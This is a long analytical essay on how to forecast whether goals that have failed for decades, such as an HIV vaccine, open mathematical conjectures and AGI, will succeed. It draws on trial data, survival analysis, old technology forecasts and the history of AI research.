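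Yet a forecaster who backed zinc selenide could have been right about the date. Its supporters had a method for making it p-type in 1988 and a working laser in 1991, and that evidence alone might have made an efficient blue LED by 1993 look likely. The zinc selenide devices wore out too quickly, and researchers abandoned them. But a forecast of whether the world will have a blue LED should add up the chances of all the routes to it, and an unpopular route adds something even if nobody can say how much.

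In both cases, the most abrupt scientific advance came years before the success that looked sudden to the public. Amano grew his clear crystal almost nine years before Nichia's announcement, and the structure of the pre-fusion protein came ten years before the first RSV vaccine was approved. At the National Ignition Facility, by contrast, the fusion yield jumped shortly before success. Specialists who read the right papers had years of warning about RSV and blue light, but they could not know from those papers whether the remaining steps would work.

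### The HIV vaccine

Researchers began testing HIV vaccines in people in 1987. The virus hides under a coat of sugar molecules that resemble the body's own, changes shape when it infects a cell, and mutates so fast that a single patient carries many variants. *V2-Specific Antibodies in HIV-1 Vaccine Research and Natural Infection* and *Navigating the Complexities of HIV Vaccine Development* list the main trials that tested whether a vaccine prevents infection.

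| Trial | Place | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX004, 2003 | North America and the Netherlands | 5,417 | No efficacy |
| VAX003, 2003 | Thailand | 2,546 | No efficacy |
| STEP, 2007 | The Americas and Australia | 3,000 | No efficacy, possibly more infections in some men |
| RV144, 2009 | Thailand | 16,402 | 31% fewer infections |
| HVTN 702, 2020 | South Africa | 5,407 | No efficacy |
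| Imbokodo, 2021 | Southern Africa | 2,636 | 25% fewer infections, not statistically significant |
| Mosaico, 2023 | The Americas and Europe | 3,900 | No efficacy |

A South African trial called Phambili tested the same vaccine as STEP and stopped when STEP did. *Nucleic Acid Vaccines Encoding Proteins and Virus-like Particles for HIV Prevention* reports that organisers also halted PrEPVacc, a more recent African trial.

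RV144 is the only one of these nine trials with a statistically significant benefit, and the margin was narrow, with 51 infections among the vaccinated and 74 among the rest. A trial of a useless vaccine has about a 2 per cent chance of favouring it this strongly, so nine such trials would have about a one in six chance of producing at least one such result. The evidence allows either of two published readings. aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) treats RV144's effect as real but modest, while de Miguel writes in *Developing an HIV vaccine, one small step at a time* that no HIV vaccine has yet demonstrated protection in a large trial.

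The HVTN 702 trial was meant to settle the matter with an improved version of the same vaccine. *Major Scientific Hurdles in HIV Vaccine Development* explains that the trial's designers matched the vaccine to South African strains, gave five injections instead of four, and replaced the adjuvant, the ingredient that strengthens the immune reaction. The immune response was stronger overall than in RV144, but slightly more people were infected in the vaccine group than in the placebo group.

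Genoveffa Franchini of the US National Cancer Institute, whose work aidsmap describes, blames the new adjuvant. She thinks the old one caused a gentler reaction that was better aimed at a vulnerable part of the virus. But *Progress and Recent Developments in HIV Vaccine Research* suggests that future vaccines use a more powerful adjuvant, which in another trial produced more antibodies from a fifth of the protein dose. HVTN 702 changed several things at once, so its result can't show which view is right. It is also possible that nothing went wrong in South Africa and the Thai result was luck.

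Animal tests have been no better at predicting whether a vaccine will work in people. The approach tested in the Imbokodo and Mosaico trials failed in people, although it had protected 67 per cent of macaques from a related virus, according to *HIV Vaccine Development at a Crossroads*.

In late 2026 the most promising approach to an HIV vaccine is germline targeting. It uses a series of different injections to train immature immune cells to make broadly neutralising antibodies, which work against many strains. Hindustan Times' *Train the cell, then deploy* reports on a 2026 study in *Nature* in which this produced protective antibody levels in an ordinary monkey for the first time. Only one animal reached those levels, and fewer than half showed any such response. The newspaper points out that germline targeting doesn't share the older vaccines' record of failure, because nobody has yet tested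 it in a large trial. GeekWeek's *Prace nad szczepionką na HIV przyspieszają. Niemcy odkryli potężne przeciwciało* quotes Mark Feinberg, the head of the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative, as saying that an effective vaccine is on the horizon, but also reports that funding cuts are forcing teams to shrink their projects.

### Testing the rule on HIV

RSV suggests a simple rule that the count of failures should restart when researchers find what the earlier attempts lacked. HIV met that condition in the same year as RSV, 2013, when researchers published detailed structures of the spike on HIV's surface before it fuses with a cell. They already had an explanation for the first HIV vaccine failures that closely resembles the one for RSV. The vaccines in VAX003 and VAX004 contained single copies of a protein called gp120, which *A Zigzag but Upward Way to Develop an HIV-1 Vaccine* notes are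 quite unlike the three-part spike on the real virus.

A forecaster who applied the rule to both viruses in 2018 would have given each a 50 per cent chance of a vaccine by 2023. Only one arrived. The rule would still give an HIV vaccine a 28 per cent chance of arriving within five years of late 2026, compared with 11 per cent if the count starts in 1987.

In 2018, researchers could see that the structure was nearly the last thing missing for an adult RSV vaccine but only one of several for an HIV vaccine. For RSV, they had a protein that could draw out the right antibodies, and they knew from palivizumab that such antibodies protect people at a practical dose. For HIV, the first broadly neutralising antibodies had protected monkeys only at levels far higher than an ordinary vaccine could maintain. Researchers had since found much stronger ones in patients, but no vaccine could make a healthy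 person produce them reliably.

A list of missing ingredients is therefore more useful for ruling out success soon than for predicting it. Even a good list can be incomplete, as Pankove's was, so having every item on it doesn't guarantee success. But the technology can't succeed while any of those items is still missing.

Trials of HIV vaccines also take years. RV144 ran from 2003 to 2009, and HVTN 702 from 2016 to 2020. If regulators were going to approve a germline-targeting vaccine by late 2031, a large trial would probably have started by now or be about to. Suppose the chance of seeing no such trial in late 2026 is 10 per cent if an HIV vaccine is going to arrive by late 2031, and 95 per cent if it isn't. The first figure is a guess that allows for a surprise from another approach or an unusually fast trial. Bayes' rule then lowers the 11 per cent estimate from the count of years to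 about 1 per cent. If the guess is 30 per cent instead, the result is about 4 per cent.

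## How often long-pursued goals are reached

The RSV vaccine and the blue LED show that success can follow decades of failure, but not how often it does. A longer list of successes wouldn't show this either, because it would leave out the goals that were never reached (survivorship bias). The same twenty famous successes could come from 25 long-pursued goals or from 2,000.

*Timing Technology* by Branwen lists successes built on ideas that had already failed. PayPal followed a series of failed online payment systems, and Bitcoin came after DigiCash, Flooz and e-gold. These examples show that an idea can work after failing several times. To find the odds, we would also need to count the companies that retried an old idea and failed again, and Branwen points out that people forget those. People also forget how close the successful companies came to failing. Google had no profitable business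 model until it copied another company's advertising auction, four years after it started.

### What a fair sample needs

To estimate how often people reach long-pursued goals, researchers have to list the goals before the outcomes are known and keep the unreached ones in the sample. They should also record how much effort each goal received, since a goal that isn't hard can go unreached for a century if few people work on it.

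The Millennium Problems meet the first two conditions. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. According to Trefethen's *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* (2026), mathematicians had settled only the Poincaré conjecture by August 2026. He dates the conjecture to 1904 and its proof to 2002. The proof came two years after the prize was announced, but the other six problems had each gone 26 years without a solution, so looking only at the solved problem would make the wait seem much too short. One success in 158 problem-years is a rate of about 0.6% a year for each problem, although a single success is compatible with a rate several times higher or lower.

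Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with unfinished cases. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they know only that those patients lived at least until then.

Suppose a sample has four goals. People reached one after 10 years and another after 30. The remaining two are still open, one after 20 years and the other after 50. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, follows the goals by age:

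- At 10 years, one of the four goals succeeds, which leaves three-quarters unreached.
- At 20 years, one open goal leaves the calculation, because nobody knows what will happen to it after that age.
- At 30 years, one of the two goals still under observation succeeds. This halves the unreached share, from three-quarters to three-eighths.

A goal of this kind therefore has an estimated 37.5 per cent chance of remaining unreached after 30 years. Leaving out the two open goals would have lowered that estimate to zero and raised the estimated yearly rate of success from 1 in 55 (two successes in 110 years of waiting) to 1 in 20 (two in 40).

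The method assumes that goals that leave the sample early are as likely to succeed as those that stay. This is reasonable when a goal leaves only because it is recent. But if people give up on hopeless goals and those goals are then dropped from the list, the assumption is wrong and the estimate is too optimistic.

### Mathematical conjectures

Mathematics has the best data, because it is usually clear when a conjecture was posed and whether it has been resolved. In 2010 *New Scientist* published an estimate, based on the waiting times for 18 solved problems, that P versus NP had about a 50 per cent chance of being settled by 2024. A reader objected that the sample contained no unsolved problems.

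Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, found dates for 144 conjectures on Wikipedia's list, of which 60 had been solved and 84 were still open. The data fitted reasonably well with a conjecture having a constant chance of about 1 per cent a year of being solved, which implies an average wait of about 100 years.

They then gave P versus NP a 41 per cent chance of being solved by 2024, but they seem to have counted from the wrong date. At 1 per cent a year, 41 per cent is the chance of solving a new problem within 53 years, the time from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated P versus NP, to 2024. By 2012, 41 of those years had already passed without a solution. The same rate gives only an 11 per cent chance for the remaining twelve years, which also passed without a solution.

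The research group AI Impacts also collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the Kaplan–Meier curve closely follows a constant yearly chance of resolution, with half of the conjectures resolved after 117 years. Davidson's figure of about 1 in 170 a year comes from this result. At that rate, a new conjecture has a 26 per cent chance of being resolved within 50 years, compared with 39 per cent at Hisano and Sornette's rate.

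Both samples consist of conjectures that people remember, which could bias the rate in either direction. Conjectures proved within a few years seldom become famous, so the samples may make conjectures look harder to prove than they are. But people may also forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make conjectures look easier to prove.

If the yearly chance is constant, a conjecture that has been open for 200 years is as likely to be settled next year as one posed last year, so past failure would be no reason to lower the estimate. But the data are too sparse to establish that the chance is constant. Hisano and Sornette found that several other curves fitted about as well. In one of them, the yearly chance is about 1.1 per cent for a conjecture 50 years old and 0.6 per cent for one 200 years old.

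Neither sample records how much effort went into each goal. Hisano and Sornette use world population, which grew by about 1.8 per cent a year, as a rough measure of the number of mathematicians. If the work on each conjecture grew at that rate, it doubled every 39 years, and a constant chance of success per year would mean that the chance per unit of work halved every 39 years. But the number of new conjectures grew about as fast as the population, so each one may have received no more attention than before.

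### Why the rate falls in a mixed group

A constant rate would also be surprising because conjectures differ in difficulty. In a mixed group of goals, the easy ones tend to be reached first, so the yearly success rate among the rest falls even if none of them becomes harder.

Suppose a sample starts with 500 easy goals, each with a fixed 5 per cent chance of success per year, and 500 hard ones, each with a fixed 0.5 per cent chance.

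| Years since the start | Easy goals left | Hard goals left | Average chance of success next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 2.8% |
| 20 | 179 | 452 | 1.8% |
| 50 | 38 | 389 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 3 | 303 | 0.5% |

The average chance of success falls by four-fifths in a century because almost all the remaining goals are hard. In this example, problems don't become harder with age and researchers don't run out of ideas, though a historian who saw only the last column might conclude that one of these had happened.

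A forecaster who can't tell which kind of goal she is looking at should still lower her estimate as shown in the last column. The calculation is the same as for a single goal with an unknown yearly chance of success. But if she has good evidence that the goal is easy, she should stay close to 5 per cent no matter how old it is.

If conjectures are resolved at a constant rate even though some are easier than others, something must offset the loss of the easy ones. Each conjecture's chance of being resolved may rise with age as mathematicians develop better methods. Or most of the easy conjectures may have been resolved before anyone listed them, so that the listed ones vary less in difficulty than they seem to.

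### Lists from 2025 and 2026

Several newer lists contain far more problems, but most are no better for estimating a rate. Thomas Bloom's website lists problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that 685 of the site's 1,105 problems were open on 31 October 2025, so 38 per cent were not. But the list was still growing, and "open" meant roughly that at least one mathematician had looked for a published solution without finding one. A search with GPT-5, an AI model, found that ten of the problems listed as open had already been solved.

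The same labels can distort a success rate. In another project, an AI system and human experts went through 700 problems that the website listed as open and reported results on 13. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this isn't a success rate of 13 in 700, because some of the 13 were old solutions the search had found in the literature, and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open.

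A sample taken from published papers has a different weakness: it underrepresents failures, because mathematicians seldom write papers about problems on which they made no progress. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) has this weakness because it collects open problems from papers that used AI. The mathematician Terence Tao describes AI's results as scattered successes in "a big sea of unreported failures", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The collection also relies on an AI system's reading of the papers' own claims to label each problem's outcome. A larger collection would help only if it recorded the year each problem was posed, because otherwise we can't calculate how long the problem has been open.

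*Formal Conjectures* (2026) has a better design because it lists problems before they are solved. It states them in a language that lets a computer check any proof, and *From Solvers to Research* notes that it includes fixed sets of research-level problems for testing. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also names its problems in advance, choosing those that seem hardest and most interesting. Over the next few years, both should show how often people or machines solve problems that were chosen while still open.

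The Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory, first appeared in 1965, with new issues every two to four years. *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook* (Khukhro and Mazurov, 2014) arranges the problems by the issue in which they first appeared and archives the solved ones, so a statistician could follow each issue's problems for up to sixty years. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) solves eight of the problems, including one from 1969. The notebook doesn't record how much work each problem received, so it can't show whether a problem lasted 57 years because it was hard or because few people tried it.

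A rate from any of these lists could soon be out of date. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that many mathematicians see recent results by AI, including several solutions to Erdős's problems, as a sudden change in what AI systems can do.

### Achievements of research fields

There is no comparable dataset for technology. In *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to his main study, Davidson uses a list of eleven achievements by scientific and engineering fields, which took a median of 75 years and a mean of 78 to complete. They include the standard model of particle physics (1895 to 1970), the periodic table (1789 to 1871) and most of the classes of antibiotics used today (1900 to 1962).

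Davidson chose these cases knowing that they had succeeded. He also chose the dates afterwards, and several of the periods measure something other than a wait for success. His period for steam power runs from the first commercial engine in 1712 to 1860, when steam supplied 80 per cent of power in the United States, so it measures how long a working invention took to spread. His period for flight starts in 1900, after most of the failures, and ends in 1969 with the Moon landing and the jumbo jet. His period for computers runs from 1945 until three billion people were connected to the internet, which nobody building a computer in 1945 was trying to achieve.

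Taken at face value, his list suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. He acknowledges that the list favours successes and divides his estimate by three to allow for this. His conservative estimate is 1/300, which gives a field about a 20 per cent chance of success within 75 years. If half of all eventual successes take less than 75 years, as on his list, about 40 per cent of such goals must succeed in the end. His correction therefore implicitly assumes about three missing failures for every two successes on the list. That is plausible, but he has no count of failures to check it against.

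Davidson gives two reasons not to correct further. Researchers would probably not keep working for decades on a hopeless goal, and most experts think AGI is feasible. But fusion power and an HIV vaccine also have long-lived research fields and experts who think success is possible, and the list leaves out such cases because it contains only successes. For the same reason, it can't show whether the yearly chance of success falls as a goal gets older.

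### Too many breakthroughs

Davidson also checks his method by applying it to several technologies at once. Researchers are trying to build many technologies that would transform society, and if the method gives each a good chance of success, it may predict more transformations than anyone should expect.

He supposes that researchers in 2020 were pursuing ten such technologies and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them will arrive in a decade. That gives each technology an average chance of less than 1 in 200 per year. He sets a looser limit of 1 in 100 on the first-trial probability, which makes sense if years of failure have already lowered the chance. If he expects fewer than 0.25 arrivals per decade, his limit on the first-trial probability is 1 in 300.

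This check is useful because it doesn't depend on which successes people happen to remember. Someone who gave each of ten new projects a first-trial probability of 1/50 would have to expect about 1.7 transformative technologies within ten years. But the result depends on how many projects are counted and what counts as transformative, and Davidson puts very little weight on the exact numbers.

He also considers how often transformative developments have occurred. If there have been two, and the chance of another in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress, the first-trial probability for AGI should be below 1/130. He admits there may be no past development with a comparable impact, so this limit is also weak.

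### Old forecasts

Old technology forecasts are a less obvious source of data. Their great advantage is that the forecasters named the goals before anyone knew the outcome, so people who score the forecasts later can't leave out the failures.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to score them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains that eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale and about 45 per cent counted as accurate. He thinks Kahn and Wiener had expected 90 to 95 per cent to come true, which would make them extremely overconfident. The panel rated forecasts such as widespread business use of computers highest, and forecasts such as human hibernation and mining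 with nuclear explosives lowest.

A success rate of 45 per cent over 33 years corresponds to a yearly chance of about 1 in 55. That is probably too high for long-pursued goals in general, since Kahn and Wiener picked innovations they thought likely. Many of the forecasts were also so vague that the experts disagreed about whether they had come true.

Earlier forecasts were no more accurate. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in that period had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of no change were neither significantly more nor less accurate than predictions of change, so "it won't happen" is not always the safer forecast. Expertise in the particular field didn't improve accuracy.

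In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine possible influences on accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon mattered. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

None of these results shows whether old goals succeed less often than new ones. To find out, researchers would have to record how long people had been pursuing each goal when the forecast was made, then compare success rates.

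### How sudden success tends to be

A goal that is still far away is unlikely to be reached soon if technologies usually advance in small steps, but slow progress is less reason for doubt if large jumps are common.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) measured jumps in 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the power of explosives. It expressed each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and suddenly gained 200, that would be a hundred years of progress. Ten events clearly brought at least a century of progress, and about a third of the trends had at least one such jump.

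On average, a trend had about one of these jumps per thousand years. A goal that is a century away at the current pace therefore has about a 1 per cent chance per decade of being reached through a jump of this size. That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Their data also mix ancient and modern records, so the rate could be different today.

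Large jumps appeared in 11 of 16 trends for a single product feature, such as a ship's size, but in none of the six trends for how well a product did its job.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. Of these, the transatlantic telegraph comes closest to following a long series of failures. Several attempts to lay a cable failed, one in 1858 worked for about a month, and a lasting connection followed in 1866. Before the cable, a message took more than a week by ship. The change was sudden because an incomplete cable can't carry messages across the ocean.

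But a sudden success can be predictable. Aeroplanes didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one flew it nonstop at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. The speed and range of aeroplanes had been improving for years before that, though the crossing record showed no sign of it.

Other jumps were harder to foresee. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance. Physicists thought a theory from 1957 ruled them out at temperatures above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 researchers found one that worked above 90 kelvin.

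In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list so that he wouldn't be picking trends for their jumps. He judged that 12 had seen a big discontinuity, and guessed that only about four would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. His sample is fairer than one chosen for jumps, but he relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement.

He also gives the waits before the first big jump, counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. Excluding printing, there are eleven, ranging from 13 to 163 years and averaging 88. Among these eleven technologies, the yearly chance of a first jump was about 0.8 per cent in the first 50 years, 1 per cent in the next 50 and 2 per cent after that. Leaving out unfinished cases can distort the apparent effect of age in this way. The yearly chance has to rise towards the end of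 any list on which every case eventually succeeds, because fewer and fewer cases remain and all of them have a jump still to come. If we add the 38 technologies without a big jump, and suppose each had been around for 150 years, the rates become about 0.17, 0.14 and 0.19 per cent, with no clear trend.

### Choosing a reference class

Different reference classes give very different forecasts for the same goal. The table applies Davidson's classes to AGI, using one virtual success and 64 years of failure up to 2020.

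| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful research fields, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| Transformative technologies that researchers are pursuing, looser limit | below 1/100 | below 8.9% |
| Past transformative developments | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
| Mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% |
| Research fields, corrected for missing failures | 1/300 | 4.2% |
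| Research fields, lower limit | above 1/3,000 | above 0.5% |

Davidson considers research fields the most informative reference class and mathematical conjectures the least informative, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. But the best data are on conjectures. Forecasters often have to choose between a class with good records and one that resembles the goal.

A narrower reference class doesn't always give a better estimate. According to Albright, about 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication came true, a far higher share than in other fields. This is equivalent to a yearly chance of about 1 in 20, compared with 1 in 55 for the whole list. Someone forecasting a new kind of computer could reasonably prefer the higher figure, although it comes from a single period in which computing advanced unusually fast, and from goals that two forecasters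 had picked as likely.

The most optimistic class in the table gives a forecast more than twenty times the one at the lower limit, while the 64 years of failure cut none of these forecasts by more than about half.

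## Seventy years of artificial intelligence

AI researchers have also pursued narrower goals than general intelligence, such as winning at chess and translating Russian. They failed at many of these for decades before succeeding, so the history of AI helps show how strongly a long record of failure in the field counts against success soon.

### The goals of 1956

In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues proposed that ten men study artificial intelligence for two months (*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*). They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. But they promised only a significant advance on one or more of these goals in the first summer. Computers might be too slow to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, they wrote, but the bigger obstacle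 was that nobody could write programs that made full use of existing computers.

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. He also made a better-known forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Communications of the ACM dates that forecast to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960.

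The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994. His expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24, and failed attempts should lengthen such estimates.

### Dreyfus's argument

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the first to make a detailed case against AI from its failures. His *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) described a pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Simon and two colleagues had announced a chess program in 1958, and in October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. Another program found a supposedly new proof of a theorem about triangles, but Pappus had already published it in about AD 300. Five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, but nobody had a system that worked well.

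Two AI researchers had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

He also offered an explanation for the failures. A good chess player first notices that part of the board looks promising or dangerous, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and only then works through possible moves one by one, or "counts out". Computers could only count out, and the number of positions grows exponentially with each move ahead. Dreyfus therefore expected programs to do well where counting out was enough and to stall elsewhere. He thought further progress would need an entirely different sort of computer, and that the only known example was the brain.

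Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's paper half a century later and judged that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus was less accurate about the near future. He wrote that no chess program could play even at amateur level, and in 1967 a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology beat him. But his explanation of the failures made his argument much stronger than a count of them, because researchers could test it against later programs.

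### Two reports and the loss of funding

ALPAC (1966), a report on machine translation by a committee advising the American government, found that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help and that "none is in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, a team at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer to produce and cost more than ordinary translation. In one test, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower.

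The committee also found translations from a 1954 demonstration more readable than recent ones. The demonstration had used simple or specially selected sentences, such as "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine." It had impressed people, but it was a poor measure of how close the researchers were to translating a scientific paper.

ALPAC thought sudden or quick success was very unlikely but didn't rule it out. Victor Yngve, a researcher the committee consulted, was convinced that fully automatic translation would come eventually. He said it required basic knowledge that researchers didn't yet have, and that nobody could predict how soon they would acquire it.

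The public drew a stronger conclusion than the ALPAC committee had. According to Hutchins (1996), people took the committee's report to mean that machine translation was hopeless, and for years it was almost shameful to admit an interest in it. Substantial American funding stopped for some twenty years. The committee was right that success wasn't near, but people treated a judgement about the next few years as one about eventual success. The twenty years that followed are also weak evidence that translation was hard, because far fewer people in the United States were working on it.

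British AI research suffered a similar setback after a 1973 report by James Lighthill. The Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of university science, had asked him to help it decide which AI projects to support. McCarthy points out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill was a specialist in fluid flow who claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. The government then ended its support for AI research in all but two universities.

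Neural networks, which learn from examples, lost most of their funding after a 1969 book proved that simple versions had serious limits. As a result, for long periods in the seventy years since Dartmouth, hardly anyone was using the method that later worked best. According to Muehlhauser, the next boom, in the 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, which applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks, and not about human-level AI.

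### Four goals that researchers reached

The table shows four narrower goals that took about forty years or more to achieve. The last column gives the estimate from the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule as of five years before each success.

| Goal | Early attempt | Reached | Chance within five years, from the count of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the world chess champion | 1956 | 1997 | 12% |
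| Beat a top Go professional | 1968 | 2016 | 10% |
| Translate general text readably without human editing | 1954 | about 2016 | 8% |
| Predict most protein structures accurately | 1975 | 2020 | 11% |

These four goals show what ended each run of failures. They are on the list because researchers reached them, so they aren't evidence that estimates of around 10 per cent were too low.

Computers succeeded at chess mostly through speed. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. Communications of the ACM reports that John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers, was disappointed that it won by computing power and not by a deep understanding of the game. Simon was right that a computer would win, but it took forty years instead of ten. Dreyfus had underestimated how well a computer could play by counting out possible moves.

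Dreyfus's explanation works better for Go. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so examining every sequence of moves quickly becomes impossible. From 2006 programmers made rapid progress by having programs play out random games from each position to see which moves tended to win. By 2013 the best programs could beat strong professionals when given a four-stone head start. The company DeepMind then trained neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions, which is close to what Dreyfus meant by zeroing in. Its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

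Translation improved more gradually. From about 1990, IBM researchers had computers learn from large collections of human-translated documents, such as the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. In 2016 Google switched to neural networks and reported about 60 per cent fewer errors on average in a test on simple, isolated sentences. Yngve had been right that knowledge of language was missing, but nobody had to write most of it down, because the systems learned it from millions of examples that did not exist in digital form in 1966.

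Researchers who predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence have had a fair test of their methods since 1994. Every two years, teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. From 2006 to 2016, the best team's typical score on the hardest proteins was about 40 out of 100 or lower. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and a redesigned version scored 87 in 2020. A forecaster watching these scores would have seen almost no sign of success until two years before it came.

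### Was computing power the missing ingredient?

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought the founders of AI had misjudged the main obstacle. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls that McCarthy, his adviser, believed existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about a trillion operations a second, a million times what AI researchers' computers could do. His colleagues thought this horribly pessimistic.

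In *AI's Sudden Boil*, Moravec argues that AI programs had hardly any more computing power in 1990 than in 1960. Computers had become much cheaper, but researchers used the savings to buy more machines, so each program still ran at about a million instructions a second, less than Moravec's estimate for an insect. Chess was the main exception, because computer companies lent researchers their fastest machines for the prestige of winning. From 1990 the speed of AI programs doubled every year, reaching a billion instructions a second in 2000. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec concluded that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware.

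If he is right, the failures before 1990 are very weak evidence about what researchers could do with fast computers. Starting Davidson's count in 1990 leaves 36 failed years by the end of 2026. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the later start raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 2.6 to 2.9 per cent. Under Laplace's rule, it raises the chance from 12 to 21 per cent.

Chess fits Moravec's claim best. Neural networks also fit it fairly well, because researchers had the basic training method by the 1980s but got dramatic results only after 2010, when they had much faster chips and more data.

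Protein prediction is a poor example of progress that depended on more computing power. DeepMind trained AlphaFold in a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips. Many organisations could have afforded that, but they lacked AlphaFold's design. AlphaFold also relied on about 170,000 known structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and no increase in computing power could have replaced them. Go is a mixed case. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee needed a large network of computers, but its successor ran on a single machine and beat that version in all 100 games they played.

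Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was also a poor guide. By about 2008, a graphics card costing a few hundred dollars could perform a trillion operations a second, but nobody built AGI in the next eighteen years. Either the brain does far more than he estimated or something else was missing too. Computing power was probably necessary for most recent advances, but McCarthy was partly right, because researchers also needed data and new methods.

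In a published exchange, Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson also asked whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the most powerful one anyone has. If the typical computer mattered most, a funder could speed up the field by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else. A few companies with enormous computers have produced most of the best-known recent systems, which suggests that the most powerful computer matters more. This supports Davidson's choice to count computing by the largest single system.

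### Cars and household robots

Driverless cars show how long the last steps can take. In 2004 the American military research agency DARPA offered a prize for a driverless car that could cross about 140 miles of desert. The best entry travelled just over seven miles. The next year, five vehicles finished a similar course, which made driverless cars seem close.

Waymo didn't open a driverless taxi service to the public until 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. By the end of 2025 it was carrying paying passengers in several American cities it had mapped, but General Motors had given up on its rival service, Cruise. People still drive nearly all the world's cars, and no car can drive itself everywhere and in all weather.

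Household robots are further behind. In 1978 McCarthy said they were anywhere from five to 500 years away, a range too wide to have been proved wrong yet. Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale for decades, but they do one job on a flat floor. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid robot called NEO, and planned to have staff steer it remotely through chores it couldn't do alone.

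Simon was wrong about the timing, but he had a good idea of which jobs would be hardest to automate. He expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work such as handling rough, irregular surroundings or meeting people face to face.

### Mathematics in 2026

Simon's prediction about an important new theorem also took much longer than ten years to come true, but AI systems now produce a lot of new mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, including claimed results on the Riemann zeta function and on a special case of the Hodge conjecture. In September it had announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium Problems.

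Some of these results are better verified than others. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a check is strong evidence that the proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and other mathematicians had had only a day or so to examine them by 7 October. We also can't calculate a success rate from the count of 722 without knowing how many problems the model attempted.

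Even so, rates based on how slowly people settled conjectures in the past are probably already out of date.

### Davidson's calculation after seventy years

If 2026 ends without AGI, Davidson's count rises from 64 failed years to 70. The table uses his formula with one virtual success and one trial per calendar year.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, as of 2020 | AGI by 2036, as of 2026 | AGI within 16 years of 2026 |
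|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
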